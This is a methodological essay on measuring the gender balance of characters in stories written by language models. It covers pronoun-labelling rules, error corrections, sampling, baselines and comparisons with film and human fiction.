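| "she" / "he" | Simple majority | Probability that θ > 0.5 | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
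| 3 / 0 | Female | 0.81 | No label |
| 9 / 1 | Female | 0.97 | Female |
| 12 / 8 | Female | 0.77 | No label |
| 120 / 80 | Female | Over 0.99 | Female |

With nine uses of "she" and one of "he", the distribution is Beta(14, 6) and the probability is 0.968, so one stray "he" doesn't prevent a label.

The rule suits fan pages better than novels. A nurse whom a novel calls "she" three times is clearly a woman, but the rule doesn't label her. If most of the unlabelled minor characters are men, leaving them out makes the cast look more female than it is. With a weaker starting distribution, Beta(1, 1), the rule would label a character female after only four uses of "she" and none of "he".

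The last row of the table is a bigger problem. A group with 120 uses of "she" and 80 of "he" has probably merged two characters, as with Marisol and Tomás. The rule will almost certainly label such a group female, because it tests only whether most of the pronouns are feminine. The label becomes more certain as the number of pronouns grows, even when the group combines two characters. An auditor should set aside any large group with a substantial minority of the other pronoun and check it by hand.

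Film software can use an actor's face or voice to infer gender even when nobody calls the character "he" or "she". But the actor's gender may not match the character's, as with Linda Hunt's role or Bart Simpson, a boy voiced by a woman. Bamman and colleagues reviewed such mismatches by hand. An auditor of prose doesn't need that check, but has no face or voice to use when the text never gives a character a gender.

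### Singular "they", non-binary characters and late revelations

Software that counts only "she" and "he" has no category for a character referred to as "they". It may leave the character unlabelled or wrongly read "they" as plural. In "Sam waved to the twins before they left", "they" could mean Sam, the twins or all three. If the software assigns Sam's pronouns to the twins, it counts too few mentions of Sam and may omit Sam altogether.

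The pronoun alone doesn't establish a character's gender either. A narrator may use "they" for a non-binary character or for a masked stranger whose gender nobody knows. An auditor can count characters as non-binary if the text states or clearly implies it, and leave other characters called "they" unassigned. Finkley and colleagues put "it" and "they" in one neutral category, while noting that "they" is often a deliberate choice for people. This made little difference to their results because only two of their 23,800 stories used "they" for a single character. With so few cases, their accuracy score is almost no evidence of how well the software handles singular "they".

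Rare categories also need more careful checking. Suppose 1% of characters are non-binary and the software finds all of them, but wrongly labels 1% of the other characters as non-binary. About half of its non-binary labels would then be false. These labels will be few, so annotators can check every one. They should also search the characters not labelled non-binary for any the software missed. Bamman and colleagues found only one character in their collection whom the fan pages describe as non-binary, Lake Ripple in *Elemental*. A single mistake would have doubled their count or reduced it to zero.

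Some stories reveal a character's gender late or change what readers believe about it. Suppose a generated novel calls a masked pilot "he" for 30 chapters and then reveals that the pilot is a woman. Bourgois and Poibeau label characters by what a reader knows at the end of the book, so all of the pilot's mentions would count as female. Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor also decide who is who from the whole text. In *Great Expectations*, they treat the convict Pip meets as a child and Pip's unknown benefactor as one person from the start.

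This rule is consistent, but it doesn't measure what readers encounter, because for 30 chapters they read about the pilot as a man. A majority rule would probably contradict the ending by labeling the pilot male, since most of the pronouns come before the revelation. The simplest solution is to use the gender known at the end for the main result, and to report how much the female share would change if each mention were counted under the gender the character appeared to have at that point.

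### Correcting the female share for errors

The correction for misattributed dialogue also works for gender labels. Let p be the true female share and q the share the software reports. Let s be the rate at which it labels women female, and f the rate at which it labels men female. Then

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the software labels 90% of women and 5% of men as female, and reports a female share of 39%. The true share is (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 40%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out because, in every 100 characters, the software misses 4 women and wrongly labels 3 men as female.

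The correction can be larger. In the French study, s was 0.934 for mentions, and f was at most 0.084 because the software labelled 91.6% of men's mentions correctly. If it had labelled all the other men's mentions female, a measured share of 40% would correspond to a true share of about 37%.

Mazières and colleagues' correction for faces instead uses the proportion of female labels that are correct, which depends on the share of characters who are women. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, 92% of female labels are correct if women make up 40% of the characters, but only 67% if they make up 10%. Because s and f don't depend on the share in this way, they are safer to apply to stories with a different gender balance.

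The software's error rates can change with the length of the stories, their genre or the model that wrote them. Suppose the software reports that 39% of characters are women in each of two models' stories. It labels 90% of women correctly in one model's stories but only 80% in the other's, and it mislabels 5% of men as women in both. The true shares of women are then 40% and about 45%. An auditor who compares short stories with novels therefore needs to measure the error rates separately for each.

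The formula also assumes that the total includes every woman and man, even those the software couldn't label. Suppose women make up 40% of the characters, but the software labels only 80% of the women and 95% of the men. If the auditor drops the unlabelled characters, the measured female share falls to 36%, even though every label is correct.

If the audit includes non-binary and unassigned characters, it needs an error rate for every combination of true category and label:

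q_i = Σ_j m_ij p_j

Here m_ij is the rate at which the software gives label i to characters in category j. Four categories produce four equations, which the auditor solves together for the true shares.

### How many labels to check by hand

To estimate s and f, people have to label a random sample without seeing the software's answers. For the two-category formula, the approximate standard error from this sample is

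SE(p) = √[p²s(1 − s)/n_F + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n_M] / (s − f)

where n_F and n_M are the numbers of women and men in the sample. With the rates in the main example, a sample of 200 women and 300 men gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. The 500 hand labels on their own would give a margin of about 4.3 points, so the software still improves the estimate. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,400 characters. These figures cover only uncertainty about the software's error rates, and the choice of stories adds more.

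The sample that annotators need depends on the measure. For a mention share, they can label the mentions in random passages from many stories. For a head count, they need the full cast of each sampled story, because random passages would favour major characters. They shouldn't sample only from the software's list of characters, which leaves out anyone the software missed.

The sample should also be spread across stories. One character in the French novels has 4,932 mentions, and a single wrong decision about a group that size could mislabel almost all of them. Checking 500 mentions of the same heroine therefore tells us much less than checking 500 mentions of different characters. Labelling every mention in a French text of 100,000 tokens took about 40 hours, so checking a sample is far more practical than labelling whole novels.

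### Language models as annotators

An auditor could give a language model the whole story and ask for a list of characters and their genders. This avoids the separate steps, but the model still has to work out which mentions refer to the same character. In Novák and colleagues' comparison, one team gave Claude Haiku 4.5 detailed instructions and a few labelled examples. The model scored 46.2, compared with 54.5 for the organisers' much older baseline program. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra training on the task scored 74.3, less than three points behind the winner. A year earlier, the best language model had trailed the best conventional system by 13 points.

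Claude Haiku 4.5's score probably understates what current models can do with English fiction. Haiku is a small model that newer ones outperform, and its score is an average that includes languages such as Latin and Ancient Greek. It also had to mark every mention in a strict format, which is much harder than naming each main character's gender.

Models have been more successful with narrower questions. Martinelli and colleagues had a small model check whether each name or description referred to the character their software had linked it to, and removed the links the model rejected. This raised the final score on the three books from 74.7 to 80.5. Bamman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro identify protagonists and antagonists from plot summaries. Its F1 score was 93.7% for major characters but 74.8% when minor ones were included. A model that labels gender rather than roles could also be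 less reliable for minor characters, because less is written about them.

None of these tests had a model label characters in stories it had written itself. If a model usually writes captains as men, it may also label a captain male when the story gives no gender. The audit would then count the captain as male instead of unassigned, an error that is easy to miss. Using a different model to label the characters may not help, since both models could have learned the same association.

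An auditor can test whether a model infers gender from a character's role by editing passages whose correct labels are known. Swapping all the gendered words and names in one copy should swap the model's labels too. Replacing them with neutral ones in another copy should change the labels to "unassigned". If the model still labels a captain male, it is inferring gender from the role. Asking the model to quote the words behind each label also lets a person quickly check whether they contain any evidence of gender.

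## Gender without casting: what models choose and what to compare it with

Casting settles the gender of almost every character in a live-action film. A script may not specify the gender of a judge or a taxi driver, but once the producers hire an actor, audiences usually see the character as a woman or a man. Casting is also limited by the budget, because every speaking part costs money, and by which actors the producers are able and willing to hire. Critics can hold the studio, the director and the casting director responsible for casting, because the credits name them.

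A language model doesn't hire actors, and a heroine costs no more to generate than a hero. A character's gender comes from random draws whose probabilities depend on the model's training and the prompt. If a story's captain is a man, perhaps nobody decided that he should be. The developer trained the model, another company may have added instructions to the prompt, and the user asked for the story, so each can blame the others. But a gender imbalance may be easier to correct in AI-written stories than in film, because one added instruction can affect every later story, while a studio has to change its hiring film by film.

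When women get a third of the speaking parts in films, actresses lose work and pay, which is why UCLA's reports treat film roles as employment. Generated novels involve no casting, so this harm doesn't arise. The case for gender balance in them has to rest on how the stories affect readers, where the evidence is thinner.

### Animated films as a test case

If casting were the main cause of the imbalance in film, the imbalance should shrink where casting matters less. Animation offers a partial test because studios still hire voice actors, but artists draw the bodies and writers can give a character such as a talking car any gender. Bamman and colleagues studied 224 animated films that were among the 50 highest-grossing films of their year in the United States, from *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937) to films released in 2025. More than three-quarters came out after 2000.

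The researchers had to rebuild parts of the live-action method. Software trained on human faces often misses a cartoon fish, and the photographs in online cast lists mostly show the voice actors instead of the characters. They therefore trained a face detector on drawn characters and made a cast list for each film by hand, with pictures of the characters. In a test on 100 of the films, their software matched a face to the right character 77% of the time.

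Between 1980 and 2025, male characters in animated films had roughly three times as much screen time as female ones, much as in live-action films. Both kinds of film moved towards parity from about 2010. In animation, however, the gender balance differed greatly between human and non-human characters. Among human characters, women and girls had a larger share of screen time than women had in live action. Animals, machines and monsters were male even more often than live-action characters were, and men voiced them about four times as often as women did.

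The overall female share therefore depends on how much screen time goes to non-human characters. Suppose female characters have 35% of human screen time and 20% of animal screen time. If humans and animals have equal time, the overall female share is 27.5%. If animals have two-thirds of the time, it falls to 25%, even though the female share within each group is the same. For the same reason, an audit of generated novels should report human and non-human characters separately.

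Bamman and colleagues suggest that writers treat male as the default gender and female as an exception that needs a reason. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it. Franchises could also contribute, because nearly 47% of the films belong to a series with at least two films in the yearly top 50, and sequels reuse characters that earlier writers invented. Hiring is a less convincing explanation for the gap between humans and animals, because the same actress can voice either. The imbalance is largest where the writers had the most freedom, which suggests that stories with no casting could be imbalanced too.

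Animated films are more male than live-action films, but they also differ in how they present female characters. Since the 1990s, a woman or girl in an animated film has been more likely than one in a live-action film to share a shot, or two successive shots, with another female character. In live-action films of this century, women have been antagonists less often than men, while the researchers found no meaningful difference in animation.

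### Talking animals in model-written stories

Model-written stories about animals also have no voice cast. Finkley and colleagues gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals and four destinations (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store), and ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, which produced 23,800 stories.

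For comparison, they used 1,327 answers people gave to a nearly identical prompt in an earlier survey, which covered only the river. The table shows the animal's gender in both sets. "Unassigned" covers animals called "it" or "they" and those the story never refers to with a pronoun. The last column leaves out unassigned animals.

| Writer | Unassigned | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
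|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Of the 23,800 animals, 513 were female and 9,673 were male. More than half of the female animals were cats. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female, compared with about 11% of the bears in the human answers. Changing the temperature made little difference.

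The number of female animals may even be too high. When the researchers checked 50 stories their software had labelled female, a fifth of the labels were wrong. Judging by the scores for the other categories, the mislabelled animals had no assigned gender. If the same is true of all 513 female labels, only about 410 animals were female, or 4% of those with a gender.

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but they compared model stories about four destinations with human answers about one. In the river stories alone, the models made 2.8% of the animals female and 31.6% male, which puts the gap with people closer to five times. The difference is still very large among animals with a gender, of which 8% were female in the models' river stories and 25% in the human answers.

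### Workers and children's stories

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite imbalance in human characters. The study asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation, and to include the character's full name. Each model wrote 7,950 openings, 75 for each of 106 occupations. Software inferred the main character's gender from the name, and agreed with hand labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000.

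Women were the main characters in about 65% to just over 80% of the stories, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and men in only five. The 35 are presumably the occupations that reached 80% in all ten models, because the median occupation in each model was more than 80% female.

Although the stories had so many women, their occupations kept the usual order, from those most associated with women to those most associated with men. Chen and colleagues compared this order with United States workforce data and with a survey of how strongly people associate each job with men or women. They used Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of all occupation pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. For the largest Gemma 2 model, tau was 0.72 with the survey and 0.62 with the workforce data. All ten models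 matched the survey more closely than the workforce data.

The researchers conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. They may be right, but the workforce data combine some occupations that the survey rated separately, such as writers and authors. These coarser categories could weaken the models' match with the workforce even if the models had learned from real employment patterns.

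Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, counted words instead of characters. They collected about 148,000 children's stories from five models. For 28,668 of these, the prompt asked only for a simple story that a child could understand. The researchers searched the stories for 14,255 gendered names and other words, such as "Patrick" and "madame", and calculated a gap for each story:

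gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

Since the female and male shares add up to one, the female share is (1 − gap) / 2. In the stories from the simple prompt, the average gap was 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.43 for GPT-4o, or female shares of about 27% and 28%. The two larger DeepSeek models had female shares of 29% and 31%. The smallest had 53%, but its stories also got the lowest quality ratings.

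### One model, three results

All three studies included GPT-4o. Its animals were mostly male when they had a gender, its workers were mostly women, and its children's stories had far more male words than female ones. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results.

| Study | Subject | What the researchers counted | Cases without a gender | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
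| Finkley and colleagues | A talking animal | The animal, by pronoun | Kept as a separate result | 3% of all animals female, 7% of gendered ones |
| Chen and colleagues | A worker in a named job | The main character, by name | Left out if the name was almost exactly neutral | Mostly women |
| Masoudian and colleagues | Anything suitable for a child | All gendered words and names | Left out if the story had no gendered words | 28% of gendered words female |

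The difference between human and animal characters probably explains part of the conflict, since animated films also have this difference. Finkley and colleagues also cite research on twentieth-century children's books, in which female human characters became steadily more common while female animals did not.

Naming an occupation could also matter. Researchers have tested models for years on whether they assume doctors are men and nurses are women, so developers have had good reason to work on such cases. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they guessed developers had not prepared for them. Chen's prompt also asked for a full name, and most first names suggest a gender. With the animal prompt, a model could easily write a short answer that referred to the character only as "the bear", without indicating a gender.

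The counting rules also differ. Chen's study counts a story about a female surgeon whose colleagues are all men as entirely female, even if most of its gendered words are male. This effect can be large in human novels, where Kraicer and Piper found nearly even numbers of female and male protagonists but about two men for every woman in the cast. A female majority among main characters is therefore weak evidence about a long story's whole cast.

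Small changes to a prompt can also change the result. When Masoudian and colleagues asked for a story that included one personality trait or a particular kind of ending, the female share of gendered words in GPT-4o's stories rose from 28% to 36%. They balanced stereotypically male traits with stereotypically female ones.

The counting rule can change which of two names seems more prominent. Elias appears in 26.5% of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected and Mara in only 16.7%, but the name Mara occurs more than twice as often in the text.

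The three studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. An auditor could find out by changing one thing at a time. For example, the same model could write about a bear, a bear who is a surgeon, a bear surgeon with a full name, and a human surgeon with a full name. Counting both the main characters and the gendered words in every story would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the measure.

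### Characters with no gender

If Finkley and colleagues had left out the animals with no assigned gender, they would have correctly reported that 5% were female and 95% were male, but readers would not have known that these figures described only 43% of the stories. Leaving out these animals can also change how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a slightly higher percentage of female animals than OLMo 3 among all stories, but less than half OLMo 3's percentage among gendered animals.

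Leaving animals without a gender does not always make a model's stories more balanced. GPT-4o gave no gender to 57% of its animals, but most of the rest were male.

Finkley and colleagues argue that this kind of neutrality erases women. They say that fiction helps to show who belongs in a society, and that a child who reads these stories will meet many animals called "he" and almost none called "she". The river stories partly support this argument. The percentage of female animals is about four-fifths lower in the models' stories than in the human answers, while the percentage of male animals is only about one-fifth lower.

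Models also left some animals without a gender more often than others, including 96% of birds and 82% of cats. According to the University of Washington, cats and birds are among the few animals that are slightly more often female than male in popular children's books. Neutral language could therefore be replacing "she" more often than "he".

However, there are good reasons to leave a character's gender open. "It" is an ordinary English pronoun for a mouse, and the human respondents also left 47% of their animals without a gender. The user had not specified the mouse's gender, and a child can imagine the mouse either way. Finkley and colleagues accept that neutral language is sometimes desirable, particularly to include people who are neither women nor men. But they don't think calling a pig "it" achieves this, and they note that the word can make a character seem more like an object.

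Comparing the models also weakens the claim that neutrality causes the shortage of female animals. OLMo 3 leaves the most animals without a gender, yet its female share of gendered animals is close to the human one. GPT-5.1 leaves fewer animals without a gender than people do, but only 1.8% of its animals are female. In its stories, "he" seems to have replaced "she" directly. Mistral Medium fits the claim, with many ungendered animals and almost no female ones. Six models are too few to establish a pattern either way.

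Much depends on what readers imagine when a story gives no gender. If they pictured every unassigned animal as male, the female share in their minds would stay at about 2%. If they pictured female animals as often as the survey respondents wrote them, when they gave a gender at all, the share would be

2.2% + 57.2% × 0.25 ≈ 17%

This is a guess, because the survey measured what people write, not what they picture while reading. An experiment could test it by asking readers to describe or draw the animal after finishing a story.

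The results may also differ in long stories. A model can easily avoid pronouns for three sentences, but repeating "the bear" through 40 chapters would sound strange, and calling a character "it" for that long might seem deliberate. Many characters left without a gender in a short story would probably get one in a novel. If they mostly became male, the imbalance would be much more obvious than in the short stories, so auditors of long fiction should test this directly.

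### What post-training can explain

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and continues with methods that reward some answers over others. Several researchers suspect that post-training causes the unusual gender patterns in stories, because developers may use it to reduce bias.

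Chen and colleagues ran their occupation prompts on GPT-2 XL, which predates modern post-training, and 82% of its protagonists were men. This is only suggestive evidence about the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than the other models and had different training data.

According to Pohl, writing for the University of California, the Berkeley researcher Nina Beguš compared 250 human stories with 80 from language models, all written from prompts about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. Early versions of ChatGPT left the characters' genders unstated. A quarter of the stories from newer models had same-sex couples, compared with 7% of the human stories. Beguš attributes this to choices developers made when they aligned the models with particular values. Her explanation is plausible, but the newer models also differed from the older ones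 in other ways, and the figure for newer models comes from fewer than 80 stories.

Better evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are published by the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can therefore test the same model before and after each training stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four versions of OLMo 3 to write about people in 15 occupations, without stating gender in the prompts. They compared the odds of a female character, meaning the probability that the character is a woman divided by the probability that the character is a man.

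The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks that software can check. If women were 40% of the base model's characters in an occupation, they would be about 68% of the last version's. If they were only 2%, the same change in the odds would raise their share to about 6%. A model can therefore write many more women overall and still make nearly all of its carpenters men.

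Part of the largest increase, from the base model to the next version, could be due to a different prompt. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, while they told the later versions to write a story about someone. All three later versions had the same instructions, and among them the odds rose by only about a third, with wide margins of error.

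Post-training also can't explain everything, because the base model already wrote a higher share of women than the United States workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined an older OLMo model, whose pre-training data linked only 28 of 220 occupations more often with women than with men. The base version of that model under-represented women even more than the data did, but the final version over-represented them in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues also used different prompts for the base model, and they discarded every text that had both male and female words or neither.

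The content of the post-training data doesn't give a simple explanation, because it was skewed towards men. In the older model's supervised fine-tuning data, 61% of the gendered links to occupations were male. The next stage used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both sets had more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned from this difference to write more women.

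In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, female words are 7.7% more common than male ones, so they make up about 52% of the two combined. Mentions of the 15 occupations are mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern can explain the change in the stories.

However, totals like these may be a poor guide to what a model learns. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, and only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words that dominate the generated stories. One of those words, the name "Elara", is almost absent from published novels but occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and 1,221 times per million in the generated ones. A small group of examples with female leads could similarly have a large effect on the gender of generated characters, although nobody has identified such a group.

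The evidence that post-training raises the share of women in stories about named occupations is fairly good for the OLMo models. There is much less evidence that it makes models leave animals without a gender, which Finkley and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. OLMo 3 writes women into most jobs more often than workforce figures would suggest, but it leaves most animals without a gender and makes most of the others male. Finkley's co-author Melanie Walsh told the University of Washington that researchers can only "poke at" most of these models "from the outside". OLMo 3 is an exception, and running the animal prompt on the four versions that Gadhia and colleagues tested would show whether "it" replaces "he" and "she" during post-training, and at which stage.

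### Choosing a baseline

A gender's measured share is high or low only relative to a baseline. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which examines the race and gender of model-written people in 41 occupations, argues that a departure from workforce figures isn't enough to establish harm. It recommends making the choice of what to represent explicit and adjustable. Auditors should therefore state their baseline and explain why they chose it, ideally before counting.

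**Parity**, usually defined as half women and half men, is the simplest baseline. It requires no outside data and doesn't reproduce an existing imbalance. It suits a large set of stories better than a single one. If a story has 12 characters, each equally likely to be a woman or a man, 23% of casts will have exactly six of each. Parity can also be the wrong standard for some settings, such as a monastery. Because an even split between women and men leaves out non-binary and unassigned characters, the auditor has to decide separately how to treat them.

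**Workforce data** give a factual standard for stories about jobs. Comparing stories with them can show when a model exaggerates a real imbalance, for example by making every engineer a man. But the data describe one country at one time, and they don't cover children, dragons or medieval queens. Using them as a target would also carry today's inequalities into stories about future or imagined worlds. Gadhia and colleagues use United States figures as a reference point and state that models need not match them.

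**Comparison with human fiction in the same genre** shows whether generated stories would make the existing supply of books more or less balanced. Choosing the books and the measure is difficult, since estimates of women's share of older fiction differ by ten percentage points or more. Human fiction can also be a very low standard. In the 300 popular children's books that Walsh examined, more than 90% of frogs and wolves were male, so a model could match human authors and still write very few female frogs or wolves.

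**Human answers to the same prompt** are the best baseline for deciding whether a model adds an imbalance, because they control for subject, length and wording. They still depend on who answers. Finkley and colleagues' respondents were followers of a data-journalism site who could win free merchandise, and 56% of those who gave their gender were women. The method is also hard to extend to novels, because few volunteers will write 100,000 words. An easier option is to ask people for an opening chapter and a list of characters, and compare these with the same parts of the generated novels.

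When **the user's request** specifies a gender, the story should be compared with that request first. If someone asks for a story about two sisters, a female majority follows from the request. Requests that mention only the reader's gender are less clear. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. They propose that, if the user says nothing about the child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the roles and activities in the stories.

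This baseline compares a model with itself, so it needs no outside figures. It can also detect a problem that parity would miss. If a model wrote only heroines for daughters and only heroes for sons, half of its main characters would be female, but no child would get a story with a main character of the other gender. But a model that gave every child a male hero would pass this test and fail on parity.

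The choice of baseline matters less when several baselines lead to the same conclusion. Models make far fewer than half of their talking animals female, and the share is also far below that in the human answers. In stories about workers in named jobs, women are well over half of the main characters, which is also well above their typical share of the workforce.

The simple children's stories are harder to judge. For four of the five models, 27% to 31% of the gendered words were female, which is well below parity but close to women's share of description in novels of the 1950s and 1960s. Award-winning children's books are a better comparison because their audience and the way they were measured are more similar. The models' stories are closer to the oldest of those books, at about 25%, than to the recent ones, which are near parity.

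## Drawing a sample from a model that can write without limit

Film researchers hardly need to sample, because they can rank the year's films by box-office receipts and watch all of the top 100. No such ranking exists for a language model's stories, since the model can write another novel for anyone who asks and nobody records how many of its stories people read to the end. An auditor therefore has to decide which stories the result should describe, then collect or generate a sample of them.

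### Default stories, requested stories and published books

The easiest stories to sample are those a model writes when the user asks for nothing in particular. Hamilton and Mimno's 20,000 stories are of this kind, and they vary little. Nearly half combine a name, a profession and a location from a list of only 61 words, and 56% of the stories from Claude Haiku 4.5 have the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A gender share measured from such stories depends heavily on the lighthouse keeper's gender. Developers can use it to see what the model falls back on without guidance, but they may learn little from it about the stories people request.

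Evidence about real requests is scarce. The best-known public source is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT released in 2024. Hamilton and Mimno found 59,276 stories derived from WildChat in the post-training data of OLMo 3. Only 2.6% of them contain any of the 11 words that appear in 88.3% of the default stories. Part of that gap could be because these stories were not written by the four models that Hamilton and Mimno tested. The subjects also differ, as the post-training stories include a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as adult content. Someone who asks for a story about Sherlock Holmes has already settled the hero's gender, so the model chooses only the gender of any new characters.

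*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The novels were sampled at random within genres and release periods, after titles with almost no sales were removed. A detection program called Pangram divided each book into short passages and judged whether a person had written each one. It flagged more than a quarter of the passages in 20% of the books. These books had 12.1% of sales around their launch and made up 10% of the top 5% of early sellers. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

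Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample shows how different published fiction is from a model's default stories, although they did not measure gender. Its four romance categories make up about 60% of the books. A love story between a woman and a man needs one of each, so AI-written books on sale could be closer to gender parity than default stories are. Their gender balance would also reflect human decisions, because an author who generates a third of a book with AI may have invented all the characters.

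Detection adds some uncertainty because, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns, the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. The paper cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contain AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some AI text in 37% of the novels they studied, but they covered a longer period and only genre fiction, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

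The auditor also has to decide whether to count every book equally. Film averages usually give each film equal weight, but the top-100 cut has already removed the films that few people saw. A catalogue of self-published books has no such cut. Suppose 90 AI-written novels sell 10 copies each and give women 30% of the dialogue, while 10 others sell 1,000 copies each and give women 55%. Women's average share is 32.5% if every book counts equally and about 53% if books are weighted by sales. The unweighted figure describes what authors are producing with AI, and the weighted one is closer to what readers encounter.

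Stories that people generate for themselves have no sales figures to weight them by. But if each story has one reader, sampling requests in proportion to how often people make them weights the stories by audience.

### Three existing collections

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, built the largest of three recent collections that an auditor could learn from or reuse. They took 10,272 human short stories, had a model turn each one into a writing prompt, and gave every prompt to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models refused 24 times and wrote 51,336 stories. The researchers used these stories to compare narrative choices, such as flashbacks and subplots, but did not report gender.

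The prompts rarely leave the main character's gender open. One asks for a story about Dr Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist, and calls her "she". But the prompts leave most of the supporting cast to the model, and the stories are public, so an auditor could exclude the characters that each prompt mentions and measure the gender of the rest.

The four-chapter stories of Rohrbacher and colleagues are closer to long stories. The collection has 1,000 English and 1,000 German stories from each of four models. The researchers measured setting, not gender. A gender audit of these stories would have to exclude the characters in the borrowed opening sentences.

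*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026), which records gender, is a collection of 25,920 film synopses of about 250 or 350 words, written by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts cover every combination of ten settings, including language, genre, temperature and the protagonist's gender (male, female or unspecified). Because the design is balanced, an auditor can compare genres within the 8,640 synopses whose prompts left the protagonist's gender unspecified, knowing that no genre has more high-temperature synopses than another.

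| Collection | Model-written texts | Length in words | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 51,336 stories | 2,900 to 6,800 on average, depending on the model | Not measured |
| Rohrbacher and colleagues | 8,000 stories | 6,500 to 9,400 on average, depending on the model | Not measured |
| Escouflaire | 25,920 synopses | 250 or 350 requested | Recorded for each character |

Escouflaire had Llama 3 8B list each synopsis's characters and their genders, but gives no error rate for these labels. The paper also doesn't calculate text share or speech share, and a synopsis has little or no dialogue to measure. An auditor should check the output against the prompt, because the two don't match in the one synopsis the paper prints. According to the paper, the prompt asked for a male protagonist, but the protagonist is a female spy, Colette Dumont, and the other four characters are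 men. Either the model didn't follow the instruction or the paper pairs the synopsis with the wrong prompt.

### Choosing prompts, models and settings

A prompt for a gender audit should not name the main characters or refer to them with gendered pronouns. "A bioarchaeologist helps the police identify burned remains" keeps the premise of the Brennan story but leaves the character's gender open. Because words like "nurse" and "soldier" still suggest different genders to most readers, the auditor needs a wide range of premises. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) cites two studies in which masculine defaults persisted under gender-neutral prompts; an audit with open prompts can detect such defaults.

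The instructions that define the model's role need the same care. Escouflaire told the models that they were a male writer, a female writer or a writer of no stated gender. Male names were more typical of the synopses from "male" writers, and female names of those from "female" ones. In French, even naming the writer's job can reveal a gender, as the feminine article does in "une scénariste".

The auditor should spread the prompts over several genres and report each genre separately, because a single average would depend on the mix of genres. The genres could follow the proportions in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample if the result is meant to describe published fiction. If it is meant to describe what users request, the auditor would need to take prompts from real conversations and separately analyse any that specify gender.

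Each result also comes from one version of a model. Rohrbacher and colleagues give the dated version of GPT-4.1 that they used, so others can repeat the work for as long as the company offers that version. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time, whereas a released film stays the same. Companies may also add their own instructions to a chatbot's prompts, so its stories can differ from those that researchers get by using the model directly.

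Temperature is hard to standardise across models because the same value can affect them differently. For this reason, Escouflaire used 0.8 for Llama and 1.0 for Mistral as the "high" setting. A reasonable plan is to generate the main sample at the temperature ordinary users get, and repeat part of it at another temperature.

For long stories, the auditor also has to choose how to generate the text. Asking for one chapter at a time makes the length more reliable, but the wording of the request can affect the cast. Rohrbacher and colleagues told the models to introduce new plot elements in every chapter, which probably brings in more new characters than a plain request to continue. They tried three versions of their prompts on the three open models. An audit of gender should also test several versions, including at least one that doesn't ask for anything new.

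Some stories will fail, and discarding them can bias the sample. Muthukumarana and colleagues dropped 4,327 of their 67,200 planned bedtime stories because of refusals and other failures. If stories with large casts exceed the length limit more often, rejecting overlong stories removes supporting characters from the audit. Auditors should therefore report how many stories they discarded, and why, for each model and genre.

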